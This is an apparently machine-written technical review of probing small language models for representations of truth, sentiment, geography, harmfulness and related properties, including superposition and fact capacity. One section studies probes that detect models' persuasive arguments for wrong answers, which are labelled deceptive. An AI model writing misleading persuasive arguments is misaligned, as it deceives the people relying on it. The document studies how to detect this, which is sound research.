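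The most direct negative result comes from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). Pushing hidden states along a direction for refusing to answer changed how often the models refused, but pushing them along a direction for correctness had no comparable effect. The few changes were similar whichever way the states were pushed. At most 10% of the models' wrong answers became correct, which is three answers in a group of 30 questions. A test this small could have missed a modest effect.

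This doesn't necessarily mean that the models ignore whether a statement is true. A direction can mark an answer as wrong without containing the right answer, so shifting the model's activations along it can't supply a fact the model lacks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, truth directions for particular subjects made the model more confident when it already favoured the right answer, but did little when it favoured the wrong one. A yes-or-no question about a given statement is a fairer test, because changing the model's verdict on the statement is enough to change its answer.

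An intervention may affect the model without changing its answers. On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B's average margin is 4.6 standard deviations above the point where it would switch to NO, while the margins for valid and invalid conclusions are less than two standard deviations apart. An intervention could therefore lower the margin for every valid conclusion to the level typical of invalid ones, and the model would still answer YES each time. A test on this model should measure the change in the margin, intervene in both directions, and compare the result with random shifts of the same length.

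## Which other semantic properties can be read from small models?

Small models might score badly on truth because they represent few abstract properties of any kind, or because truth in particular is hard for them. Probes for other properties can help distinguish these explanations. Much of this work dates from 2023 and covers the GPT-2 and Pythia models. Even versions with under 100 million parameters encode what language a text is in and whether a word is positive or negative. Results are much weaker for harmful statements and for arguments in favour of wrong answers, but this may be partly due to flaws in the tests.

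### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote short film reviews from a template, with an adjective and a verb that were both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"). They used five methods to compute a sentiment direction from the hidden states at the adjectives: difference of means, logistic regression, principal component analysis, k-means and distributed alignment search. The k-means method splits the states into two clusters without labels and takes the line between their centres. Distributed alignment search adjusts a direction until swapping values along it changes the model's output as much as possible.

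In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the five sentiment directions had cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, compared with at most 0.02 with a random direction. The directions found by logistic regression and difference of means were about 8 degrees apart. For truth in LLaMA-2-13B, the unequal effects of the directions found by these two methods suggest that they were about 66 degrees apart. This comparison favours sentiment, though, because a first-layer state mostly reflects the word itself.

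GPT-2 Small can also process negation. In 27 examples, including "Don't doubt it", Tigges and colleagues measured the negated word's position along the sentiment direction in the 1st and 10th layers. It switched sides in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. By contrast, the truth direction that Vicidomini fitted to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B reversed under negation. Combining "don't" with "doubt" is similar to combining "not" with "a star", and GPT-2 Small can do it despite being much smaller than Qwen2.5-1.5B. An inability of small models to process "not" is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal.

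Tigges and colleagues tested whether the models use the direction by taking pairs of prompts with opposite sentiment and replacing one prompt's value along the direction with the other's. In Pythia-1.4B, at the best layer, the direction from distributed alignment search flipped the model's prediction for every template review and for 54% of real review phrases. The difference-of-means direction flipped 82% of the template reviews and 17% of the real phrases, and a random direction flipped almost none. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains on the model's output. The real phrases include only ones that the model already classified correctly. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

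Sentiment can therefore be decoded from these small models, the decoding transfers from templates to real reviews, and sentiment affects what the models write. Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could do a harder task, in which one person loves parties, another hates them, both receive an invitation, and the model has to complete "John feels very" with "excited" or "nervous". Smaller models may still encode each person's attitude, since the task tested the models' answers without using a probe.

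The stories give another reason to probe a small model's hidden states at several tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, changing the information stored at the commas affected the answer about as much as changing the phrases before them. When full stops replaced the commas, changing the information at the full stop had only 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrase if the question followed immediately, but 1.15 times the effect if 22 irrelevant tokens came first. A model may therefore store less information at the full stop of a short factual statement than at a full stop in a longer text.

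*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether one direction is enough to represent sentiment. It compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event to test whether the way a sentence is used changes its sentiment representation. The paper cites Di Palma and colleagues (2025), who decoded sentiment with linear classifiers at every LLaMA model size they tried. If one direction is incomplete, that would not count against the small models, since Tigges and colleagues suspected that their own direction could split into more specific ones.

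### From languages to facts about people

A linear probe can draw on thousands of coordinates, so a good score doesn't reveal how compactly a model stores a property. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited their probes to a few neurons, the individual units in the small neural network inside each layer. This method, sparse probing, uses

$$p(a) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j\Big), \qquad |S| \leq k$$

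where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $S$ is a set of at most $k$ neurons. To choose the set, the researchers kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes, trained a probe on them, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated this until $k$ remained. They tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

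Some neurons responded almost only to one language or one kind of document. In the 70-million-parameter model, switching off a single neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, switching off a single neuron raised the error by 0.2%. So the smallest model encodes and uses the fact that a text is in French, and it depends more on a single neuron to do this than the larger model does.

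The effect of model size varied by feature. Parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" took about as many neurons in small models as in large ones. Larger models needed fewer neurons for programming languages and for facts about people, such as their occupation or whether they are alive. For some of the simplest features of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may split one feature into several, for example by using different neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, in code and in shouting.

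To explain the rest, they hypothesize that models learn features roughly in order of how much each one improves prediction, so small models learn the common features and only larger models also learn the rare ones. This fits the contrast between grammar and facts about people. But a feature that takes many neurons in a small model can still be fully decodable, so we can't use the compactness results to determine which features small models lack.

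Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a neuron that detects falsehood, using true and false statements from CounterFact. Probes with few neurons did poorly. Performance kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where the probe reached 90% accuracy at the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected the model's confusion at an unexpected word instead of falsehood. Truth probes in general may similarly be detecting how probable the text is.

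A model can have a truth direction without having a falsehood neuron, because many neurons can each add a little to the same direction in the hidden state. Vicidomini's probes on hidden states found such directions in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The lack of a falsehood neuron does show that models store truth differently from the language of a text, which a researcher can find by checking one neuron at a time.

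### Places and dates

To tell where Cleopatra belongs in history or where the Caspian Sea lies, a model has to have learned something about that particular name. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested this with the names of about 40,000 places around the world, further places in the United States and New York City, historical figures, works of entertainment, and news headlines. A linear probe read the hidden state at a name's last token and predicted latitude and longitude, or a date. They scored it by

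$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the correct value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

The models included six versions of Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion. Linear probes recovered both place and time, and larger models scored higher. In LLaMA-2, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised the score from 0.88 to 0.91 for places around the world and from 0.22 to 0.36 for places in New York, most of which are obscure. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units improved the score by at most 0.02 and sometimes lowered it, as it did for headlines in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, from 0.56 to 0.47.

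The difference between the Pythia and LLaMA-2 families was larger. Gurnee and Tegmark call it striking and suspect that the cause is training data, which was 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 trillion for LLaMA-2. The largest Pythia and the smallest LLaMA-2 are almost the same size, so parameter count can't explain a gap between them. In 2021, Bastien Liétard and colleagues found only limited geographical knowledge in language models of up to 345 million parameters, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to the models' size. Given the Pythia results, the amount of training text could be an equally good explanation.

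A probe can also reach a high $R^2$ on a model that doesn't contain a map. Suppose a model encodes only which country each place is in. The probe can learn each country's average coordinates from its training data and predict those. Its $R^2$ is then the share of the variance in coordinates that lies between countries. If that share were 0.85, the probe would score 0.85 without any information about positions within a country.

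To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the training data and tested the probe on it. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, with 0.5 being chance. In LLaMA-2-7B, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.17, so the model encodes more than which country each place is in. For New York, with one borough left out at a time, it rose from 0.33 to 0.47, which is close to chance. Repeating the test on Pythia-160M would show whether a very small model encodes any geography beyond which country a place is in, which its $R^2$ alone can't establish.

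### Harmful statements

The evidence on harmfulness seems to show a sharper effect of size. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, adapted CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements and ran it on 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The safe statement in a pair either negates the harmful one or expresses an opposing view in other words. The researchers added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and scored it by

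$$\frac{p(x\ \text{Yes}) + 1 - p(x\ \text{No})}{2}$$

where $p$ is the probe's output. The score should be high for safe statements and low for harmful ones.

Accuracy reached 0.75 in 28% of the layers of models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers of smaller models. These groups differ in much more than size, however. The smaller models are DeBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and models that combine two copies of BERT, while the larger ones are all versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, which are newer. The two Gemma models with 2 billion parameters also count as small by the definition used here. Because the percentages are of layers rather than models, several small models could each have one layer that reaches 0.75.

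CCS makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose that a model clearly marks harmful statements, and that the mark is the same whether "Yes" or "No" follows. If the probe reads this mark, it gives both versions the same output $q$, and the score is

$$\frac{q + 1 - q}{2} = 0.5$$

for every statement. The CCS training formula also penalises such a probe, because the two outputs should add up to 1. The method can therefore succeed only if the hidden state represents whether "Yes" is a *fitting* answer to the statement. GPT-2 could encode harmfulness perfectly well and still be at chance on this test.

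Sadiekh and colleagues found that extra training on tasks such as hate-speech detection improved the small models' results, much as instruction tuning did for the large ones. Some of the deficit is evidently due to training rather than size. A supervised linear probe on the bare statements, without "Yes" or "No", would be a fairer test of whether small models encode harmfulness at all.

### Arguments for wrong answers

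The strongest claim that a property is missing from small models concerns deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and two DeepSeek models with extra training in reasoning, which had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers took MMLU exam questions in subjects such as marketing, nutrition and philosophy, and reduced each to two options. Each model then wrote a short, persuasive argument for the right option and another for the wrong one. The instructions allowed it to put persuasiveness before accuracy and told it not to mention the other option. An evaluator model checked whether each argument supported the assigned option, so that the researchers could filter out those that didn't. They then trained logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token to tell arguments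 for wrong options ("deceptive") from arguments for right ones.

The probe's accuracy was about 50% for the 1.5B models, 70% to 80% for the plain 7B and 14B models, and over 90% for the 7B reasoning model. In each model, it was near chance in early layers and highest about two thirds of the way through the network. The reasoning model did better than a plain model twice its size, so training matters here as well. Boxo and colleagues describe the smallest models' accuracy as chance in their summary, but elsewhere say only that it was below 70% for models under 3 billion parameters.

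A 1.5B model can encode whether a claim is wrong. Vicidomini's linear probe had an AUROC of 0.854 on simple CounterFact statements with the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Something about the arguments must make the task harder, and there are several possible reasons.

One is that the small model didn't do what it was told. Boxo and colleagues report that 66.5% of responses from the 1.5B Qwen model counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% from the 14B model. If these figures refer to the arguments for wrong options, a third of the small model's "deceptive" texts carry the wrong label. We can work out how much this matters. Suppose that all arguments for right options are as intended and a share $q$ of those for wrong options are. In a balanced test, a perfect detector of wrong arguments would agree with the labels in a share

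$$\frac{1 + q}{2}$$

of cases, which is 83% for the small model and 90% for the large one. Filtering should raise both figures. Disobedience could therefore explain a gap of about six points, but not a fall from 80% to chance.

Missing knowledge could explain more. The prompt is the same for right and wrong options, so a model that doesn't know the answer argues for whichever option it was given in the same way. If the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and the probe guesses on the rest, the probe's best accuracy is $(1+k)/2$. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 32% of Vicidomini's test facts correctly, and $k = 0.32$ gives 66%. This would fit the reported accuracy of below 70%, but not a result at chance. It is only an estimate, because exam questions may be harder or easier for the model than CounterFact, and Boxo and colleagues give no scores for the models' own answers.

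The position of the probe may add to the problem. The model writes many tokens between reading the question and finishing its argument. It may have represented the assigned option as wrong at the start without carrying that information to the last token. Boxo and colleagues got lower accuracy when they combined the states across all tokens, but they don't report separate probes at the question or the assigned option.

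Each model also wrote the text on which its own probe was tested, so the writer and the reader changed together. Larger models may have written wrong arguments that are easier to recognise. To separate the two, researchers could have the 1.5B model read the 14B model's arguments, and the reverse:

| Probed model | Arguments by the 1.5B model | Arguments by the 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | about 50% (reported) | not reported |
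| 14B | not reported | 70% to 80% (reported) |

If the 1.5B model's probe did well on arguments written by the 14B model, the failure would come from the small model's writing. If the 14B model's probe did well on arguments written by the 1.5B model, those arguments would contain a usable difference that isn't available from the small model's hidden states.

The larger models' high scores should also be compared with a baseline. Boxo and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to judge the arguments, but did not train a classifier on the text with the same labels as the probe. Such a classifier can do surprisingly well. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for what a user's request requires, such as a web search, a calculation or a change to an outside system. The probes identified all three aspects correctly for 92.5%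 to 94.8% of requests, while classifiers that used only the text reached 83% to 86%. On requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to 58% to 62% and the text classifiers to 36% to 39%. This comparison is good evidence that the probes use more than wording, which a high probe score alone could not show.

The probe that Boxo and colleagues trained detects something closer to ordinary falsehood, spread over a longer text. Even a perfect probe in this experiment wouldn't detect an intention to deceive. They acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on request may differ from real deception, and that models may lack the consistency that intentions require.

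### Removing the direction again and again

Boxo and colleagues also used iterative nullspace projection to estimate how many directions separate the two kinds of argument. They trained a linear probe, removed its direction from every hidden state, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. With the probe's direction $w$ scaled to length 1, each round replaces a hidden state $h$ with

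$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The number of directions is the number of rounds it takes for accuracy to fall to chance. It was about 20 for Qwen2.5-3B and nearly 100 for both the 7B reasoning model and Qwen2.5-14B, which suggests that larger models represent deception in many more ways.

The count is a poor measure of that, because a single difference can remain after many rounds. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average states of the two groups. Removing a probe direction at an angle $\varphi$ to $\Delta$ leaves a difference of length $\|\Delta\| \sin\varphi$. Logistic regression often finds a direction well away from $\Delta$. If the angle were 80 degrees in every round, 74% of the difference would remain after 20 rounds and 22% after 100. All of those directions would come from one line through the hidden states, which is the same problem as in Roger's repeated runs of CCS.

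Larger models also have wider hidden states, which make it easier for logistic regression to overfit and skew the direction it finds. The probe's starting accuracy also affects the number of rounds. Suppose each round reduces the separation between two normally distributed groups by a tenth. A probe that starts at 65% accuracy then drops below 52% after 20 rounds, and one that starts at 90% does so after 31. The method itself therefore produces some of the gap between 20 and 100, though this effect would not account for a fivefold difference.

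A simple check would be to remove the difference of means instead, as Roger did. If accuracy fell to chance after one or two rounds, the high counts would be due to how logistic regression fits its directions. Either way, the signal in the 3B model lasts for 20 rounds and so is not noise, which means at least one small model does distinguish its right arguments from its wrong ones.

### What separates the easy properties from the hard ones

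Small models can represent some abstract properties. GPT-2 Small represents "positive" along one direction, and "positive" is no less abstract than "true", since it applies to films, people and parties alike. The two properties differ more in what information a model needs beyond the text than in how abstract they are.

| Property | Evidence from small models | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
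| Language of a text | A single neuron at 70 million parameters | The words themselves |
| Sentiment | One direction at 85 million | Word meanings and nearby negation |
| Place and date | Readable in Pythia, better with size | A learned fact about each name |
| Truth of a simple statement | AUROC mostly 0.75 to 0.90 from 0.5 to 3 billion | A learned fact, compared with the statement |
| Harmfulness, by CCS | Rarely 0.75 accuracy below 2 billion | A judgement of whether "Yes" fits the statement |
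| Argument for a wrong answer | About chance at 1.5 billion | A learned fact, carried through a long text |

A review's sentiment depends largely on its words, and a few thousand common words cover most reviews. Judging places, dates or truth requires many separate facts, because knowing where Paris is doesn't help a model locate Bissau. Missing facts can therefore lower a small model's score on truth, but they hardly affect its score on sentiment. The amount of computation also matters. Pythia-1.4B represents the sentiment of a review, but only the 2.8B model could keep track of which of two people likes parties, a task that requires no outside facts.

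The order in the table may exaggerate the contrast, because researchers also tested the properties differently. They tested sentiment with supervised probes and hidden states read at the emotional word, harmfulness with a method that uses no labels, and deception at the last token of a text that the model wrote. Sentiment might look nearly absent from GPT-2 too if researchers tested it with CCS at the end of a long review.

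## Do small models lack the facts, or the room to represent them?

A model needs a stored fact to check whether a statement is true, and small models store fewer facts than large ones. Their hidden states are also narrower, so even when a model has stored a fact, its representation may be hard to detect among everything else in the hidden state. Training on more factual text would help with missing facts, and a wider hidden state would help with a lack of room. The two problems are hard to tell apart in practice because wider models usually store more facts.

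### Counting the facts a model knows

To measure the know-rate, Vicidomini gives a model 200 CounterFact sentences without their endings and has it generate up to eight tokens, always choosing the most probable one. A fact counts as known if the right answer appears in the continuation. The 14 small models correctly completed between 52 (26%, Granite-1B) and 85 (42%, Llama-3.2-3B) of the facts. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance.

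The know-rate is a rough lower bound on what a model knows. After "The capital of France is", a model that knows the answer could still use up its eight tokens on "one of the most visited cities in Europe". The know-rate also understates how often a model knows enough for a truth probe, which only has to distinguish the right answer from one wrong answer in each minimal pair. A model that can't tell whether someone's native language is French or Dutch may still have ruled out Korean. However, lucky guesses can inflate the know-rate, because a model that answers "English" for everyone will sometimes be right.

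Recall varies even more between kinds of fact than between models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, had 31 models complete sentences about capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, and company founders and headquarters. Overall accuracy rose from 13% for Pythia-160M to 53% for Pythia-12B, and from 28% for Qwen3-0.6B-Base to 64% for Qwen3-14B-Base. Yet no Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters named any book's author correctly, while models with at least 1.4 billion got 85% or more of the capitals and official languages right. A know-rate of 35% can therefore combine kinds of fact that a model knows very well with kinds that it doesn't know at all.

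The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model gives the answer it remembers. Fouilhé and colleagues found that when the prompt began with a false answer, changing only the phrasing of the question shifted the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. Few prompts contradict a model's memory like this, but the result is a reason to test each fact with more than one wording.

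Factual knowledge also depends more on model size than language ability does. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. The logarithm of size explained 81% of the variance in their factual score but only about half of the variance in a score for vocabulary, grammar and sentence meaning, and the factual score rose twice as steeply. This fits the finding that GPT-2 Small represents sentiment well. However, the factual score is an average of results on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, not the share of facts a model knows. Part of TruthfulQA is multiple choice, where guessing earns points, which may be why a model with 135 million parameters scores 0.234 and Qwen2.5-0.5B only 0.203.

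### How many facts fit into a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how much a model could know if training went as well as possible. They invented people, chose each person's details at random, and trained models with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on the resulting biographies. Because the details are random, a model can't guess them from anything else it knows, and the number of bits needed to store them follows from the number of options. There were 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, so one person takes

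$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. After some further training, they could answer questions about the people, so they had not just memorised sentences.

The figure of two bits per parameter assumes ideal conditions. The table shows how much a model with 0.5 billion parameters could store under less favourable conditions, ignoring the few extra bits needed for names. An exposure is one statement of a fact in the training text.

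| Condition | Bits per parameter | People stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 21 million |
| 1,000 exposures, then compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 7 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 10 million |
| 100 exposures, with seven junk tokens for every useful one | 0.05 | 0.5 million |

Junk text reduces capacity far more than anything else in the table, but mainly for rare facts. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the same amount of junk reduced capacity by a factor of only 1.3. With 100 exposures, marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, shrank the reduction from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

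Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites both the figure of 2 bits per parameter and a later figure of 3.6, from work by Morris and colleagues on how much text GPT-style models memorise. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata in 100 training passes.

Storing a person's native language, one kind of fact in the truth tests, would take 5 bits if 32 languages were equally common. At 2 bits per parameter, Qwen2.5-1.5B could hold 3 billion bits, or 600 million such facts. It failed to complete two thirds of the CounterFact prompts, although the facts they test would easily have fitted. Within a model's capacity, the training text largely determines which facts it learns. Qwen2.5-1.5B probably lacks these facts because its training text mentioned them too rarely,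 or because it used its capacity for other things, such as grammar, code and more common facts.

### More features than dimensions

The figure of 2 bits per parameter describes a model's weights, so it doesn't measure how much room the hidden states have to represent features. Qwen2.5-0.5B has a hidden state of 896 numbers, which could represent only 896 features if each had its own dimension. Storing more features than that, in overlapping directions, is called superposition.

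The standard demonstration is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by Elhage and colleagues. Their network receives a list of feature values $f$, compresses it into a shorter vector $h$, and tries to reconstruct the list:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. When the network has two dimensions for five features, its solution depends on how often the features occur. If they are usually present, it gives the two most important features a dimension each and doesn't represent the other three. If they are usually absent, it represents all five and arranges their directions in a pentagon.

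In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. When only one feature is present, with a value of 1, reading along its direction gives 1. Reading along the other four directions gives interference, which is 0.31 for the two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, although those features are absent. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a small negative $b$ can remove the 0.31, but it also shrinks the correct value. Interference adds up when several features are present at once, so this method works only for rare features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes interference as the distortion that comes with fitting more features into a network.

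Superposition could make a linear probe fail on a feature that the model represents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example in which two rare features share one dimension, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU recovers each feature almost perfectly, but the best linear estimate of either explains only half of its variance. They conclude that a low linear-probe score doesn't show that a feature is absent.

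This warning matters less for truth probes than it seems to, because a truth probe only has to rank statements, which is easier than recovering exact values. If each of the two features is present 5% of the time, ranking inputs by $h$ detects the first feature with an AUROC of 0.976.

The toy models also don't imply that a small hidden state would lose truth in particular. A toy network drops its least important features first. Whether a language model would drop truth early depends on how much representing truth helps it predict text.

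### How much noise do other features add?

We can estimate the effect of width on a truth probe. Suppose that the hidden state contains truth along a unit vector $u$, with $t = 1$ for true statements and $t = -1$ for false ones, and that $k$ other features are active, with values $f_j$ and unit directions $w_j$. A probe that reads along $u$ then gets

$$u \cdot h = t + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j\,(u \cdot w_j)$$

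The sum is the interference. Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions have an average overlap of 0 and an average squared overlap of $1/d$. If the other features have a strength of 1 and point in random directions, their contributions mostly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

Quadrupling the width halves the noise. With 50 active features, the noise is 0.24 at a width of 896 (Qwen2.5-0.5B), 0.16 at 2,048 (Llama-3.2-1B) and 0.08 at 8,192, the width of some of the largest open models.

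The narrow model is three times as noisy as the wide one, but its noise still has a standard deviation of only 0.24. True and false statements are 2 apart on this scale, more than eight standard deviations, so the AUROC would be practically 1 at any of these widths. The noise would have to be about 2 to lower the AUROC to 0.762, the score of a probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B. That would require about 3,500 active features, or 50 features that are each about eight times as strong as truth.

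In either case, the truth direction would account for only about 0.1% of the variance in the hidden states. Poulis and colleagues measured 17% for simple statements about cities in an 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.5% even for sums with three operations. Truth should account for a smaller share in CounterFact, which is more varied than statements about cities, but 0.1% would be remarkably low.

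The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The number 50 is a guess and not a measurement.
- Training may not leave directions random. It could separate features that often occur together, which would reduce the noise, or align them, which would increase it.
- The contributions have to be independent. At a width of 896, a typical overlap is 0.033, and if all 50 pushed the same way they would add up to 1.67, enough to make a true statement look false.
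- The probe reads along $u$ itself. A trained probe can tilt its direction to avoid interference. If the same 50 features were active in every statement, a probe with 896 coordinates could cancel them all. Noise remains only because different statements activate different features.

Some evidence suggests that width constrains language models in general. In one toy model that Shi and colleagues describe, superposition makes the prediction error fall in inverse proportion to width. A fit to real language models gave a similar result, with an exponent of 0.91 instead of 1. The fit doesn't show that interference is the cause, and wider models usually have more parameters too.

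### Two explanations for the same scores

Both explanations predict how the probe scores should differ between Vicidomini's 14 models. For knowledge, we can use the earlier formula for a probe that reads every known fact perfectly and guesses on the rest, $1 - (1-k)^2/2$, where $k$ is now the know-rate. For width, suppose that interference is the only source of error and that truth is equally strong, relative to the other features, in every model. The separation between true and false statements then grows with the square root of the width. If we take the strength of truth from the score of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the expected score at width $d$ is

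$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.762)\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{896}}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ as before. The last column repeats the measured scores of the full linear probe for comparison.

| Model | Width | Facts completed (of 200) | Expected from knowledge | Expected from width | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 55 | 0.74 | (0.76) | 0.76 |
| Granite-1B | 1,024 | 52 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
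| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 64 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Granite-3B | 1,536 | 68 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 62 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 2,048 | 63 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2,048 | 66 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 72 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 76 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2,048 | 79 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
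| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 71 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 2,304 | 69 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 75 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 85 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The width formula, which had one number fitted to the data, gives estimates within 0.03 of the actual score for every model except OLMo-2-1B and Phi-2. The knowledge formula had no fitted numbers, and its estimates are too low for the same 12 models, as they should be if the know-rate is a lower bound. If we assume that each model knows 1.3 times as many facts as it completed, the knowledge estimates come within 0.04 for those 12 models and still fail for the other two.

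We can't tell from this table which explanation is right. Among the 12 models, the measured score has a correlation of 0.88 with the logarithm of width and 0.84 with the know-rate, but width and know-rate have a correlation of 0.83 with each other. Leaving out two models because they don't fit also makes both explanations look better supported. With all 14, the correlations with the score drop to 0.30 for width and 0.42 for know-rate, and with so few models either could be due to chance.

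Comparisons at a fixed width are more informative, and they suggest that small models lack the facts rather than the room to represent them. The three versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters have the same width and number of layers. The version specialised for code completed 63 facts and scored 0.848, while the other two completed 76 and 79 facts and scored 0.882 and 0.883. That difference is small enough to be partly chance, but the drop from common facts to CounterFact within Qwen2.5-1.5B is too large for that. The hidden state has 1,536 dimensions in both cases, so it evidently has room to mark a statement as true or false when the model has learned the fact. The false alternatives to the common facts may be more obviously wrong, which would also help the probe, but that advantage would still come from what the model has learned.

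### Two models with the same width and similar knowledge

OLMo-2-1B's probe score of 0.644, against 0.831 for Llama-3.2-1B, is still unexplained. The two models have the same width and number of layers, and the difference in how many facts they completed is well within sampling error. Under the knowledge formula, a model that scores 0.644 would know 16% of the facts, half as many as OLMo completed.

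Collado-Montañez and colleagues provide a second measure of the two models' factual knowledge, on which OLMo scores higher (0.319 against 0.262). A shortage of facts is therefore very unlikely to explain OLMo's low probe score. OLMo also completed more facts than Granite-1B or TinyLlama. Vicidomini nevertheless describes it as knowing few facts but knowing them well. He ranks the models' knowledge by how many of the 33 kinds of fact pass his probe-based threshold, which puts OLMo (13) below Granite-1B (17) and TinyLlama (22).

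The way Llama-3.2-1B was made doesn't explain its probe score either. Meta cut down a larger model and trained the result on larger models' outputs. TinyLlama, like OLMo, learned from text alone. It has the same width and basic design as Llama-3.2-1B, and its probe score is also 0.831.

The two models that fit neither explanation, OLMo-2 and Phi-2, each have a design that no other model in the comparison shares. Most of the models rescale the hidden state before each attention and MLP step, but OLMo-2 does so afterwards. Phi-2 runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input instead of one after the other. This could be a coincidence, since there is only one model of each design and the training data also differ.

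OLMo may also retrieve facts without checking sentences against them. Completing "The native language of Marie Curie is" only requires the model to retrieve the answer. To mark a finished sentence as true or false, the model must also compare that answer with the word in the text and represent the result at the full stop. A researcher could test this by measuring how often OLMo gives the true ending of a pair a higher probability than the false one. If it does so about as often as Llama, OLMo has the facts, and the models differ in how they process the sentence once the answer appears.

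### Does knowledge make truth one-dimensional?

Vicidomini proposes that a lack of facts and a lack of room to represent them are linked. He argues that when a model knows a fact, the truth of a statement about it lies mostly along one clean direction. When the model doesn't know the fact, he says, a weak truth signal is spread over many superposed features, and a single direction misses most of it. He measures this spread by the gap between the scores of the full linear probe and the single direction, and reports that the gap shrinks within each model family as the know-rate rises.

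His own results don't support this claim. If it were right, the two changes in each row of this table would have opposite signs.

| Comparison | Change in facts completed (of 200) | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | +9 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | +12 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base to instruction-tuned | +3 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2, 1B to 3B | +13 | −0.023 |
| Granite, 1B to 3B | +16 | +0.006 |
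| Gemma-2-2B, base to instruction-tuned | −2 | −0.091 |

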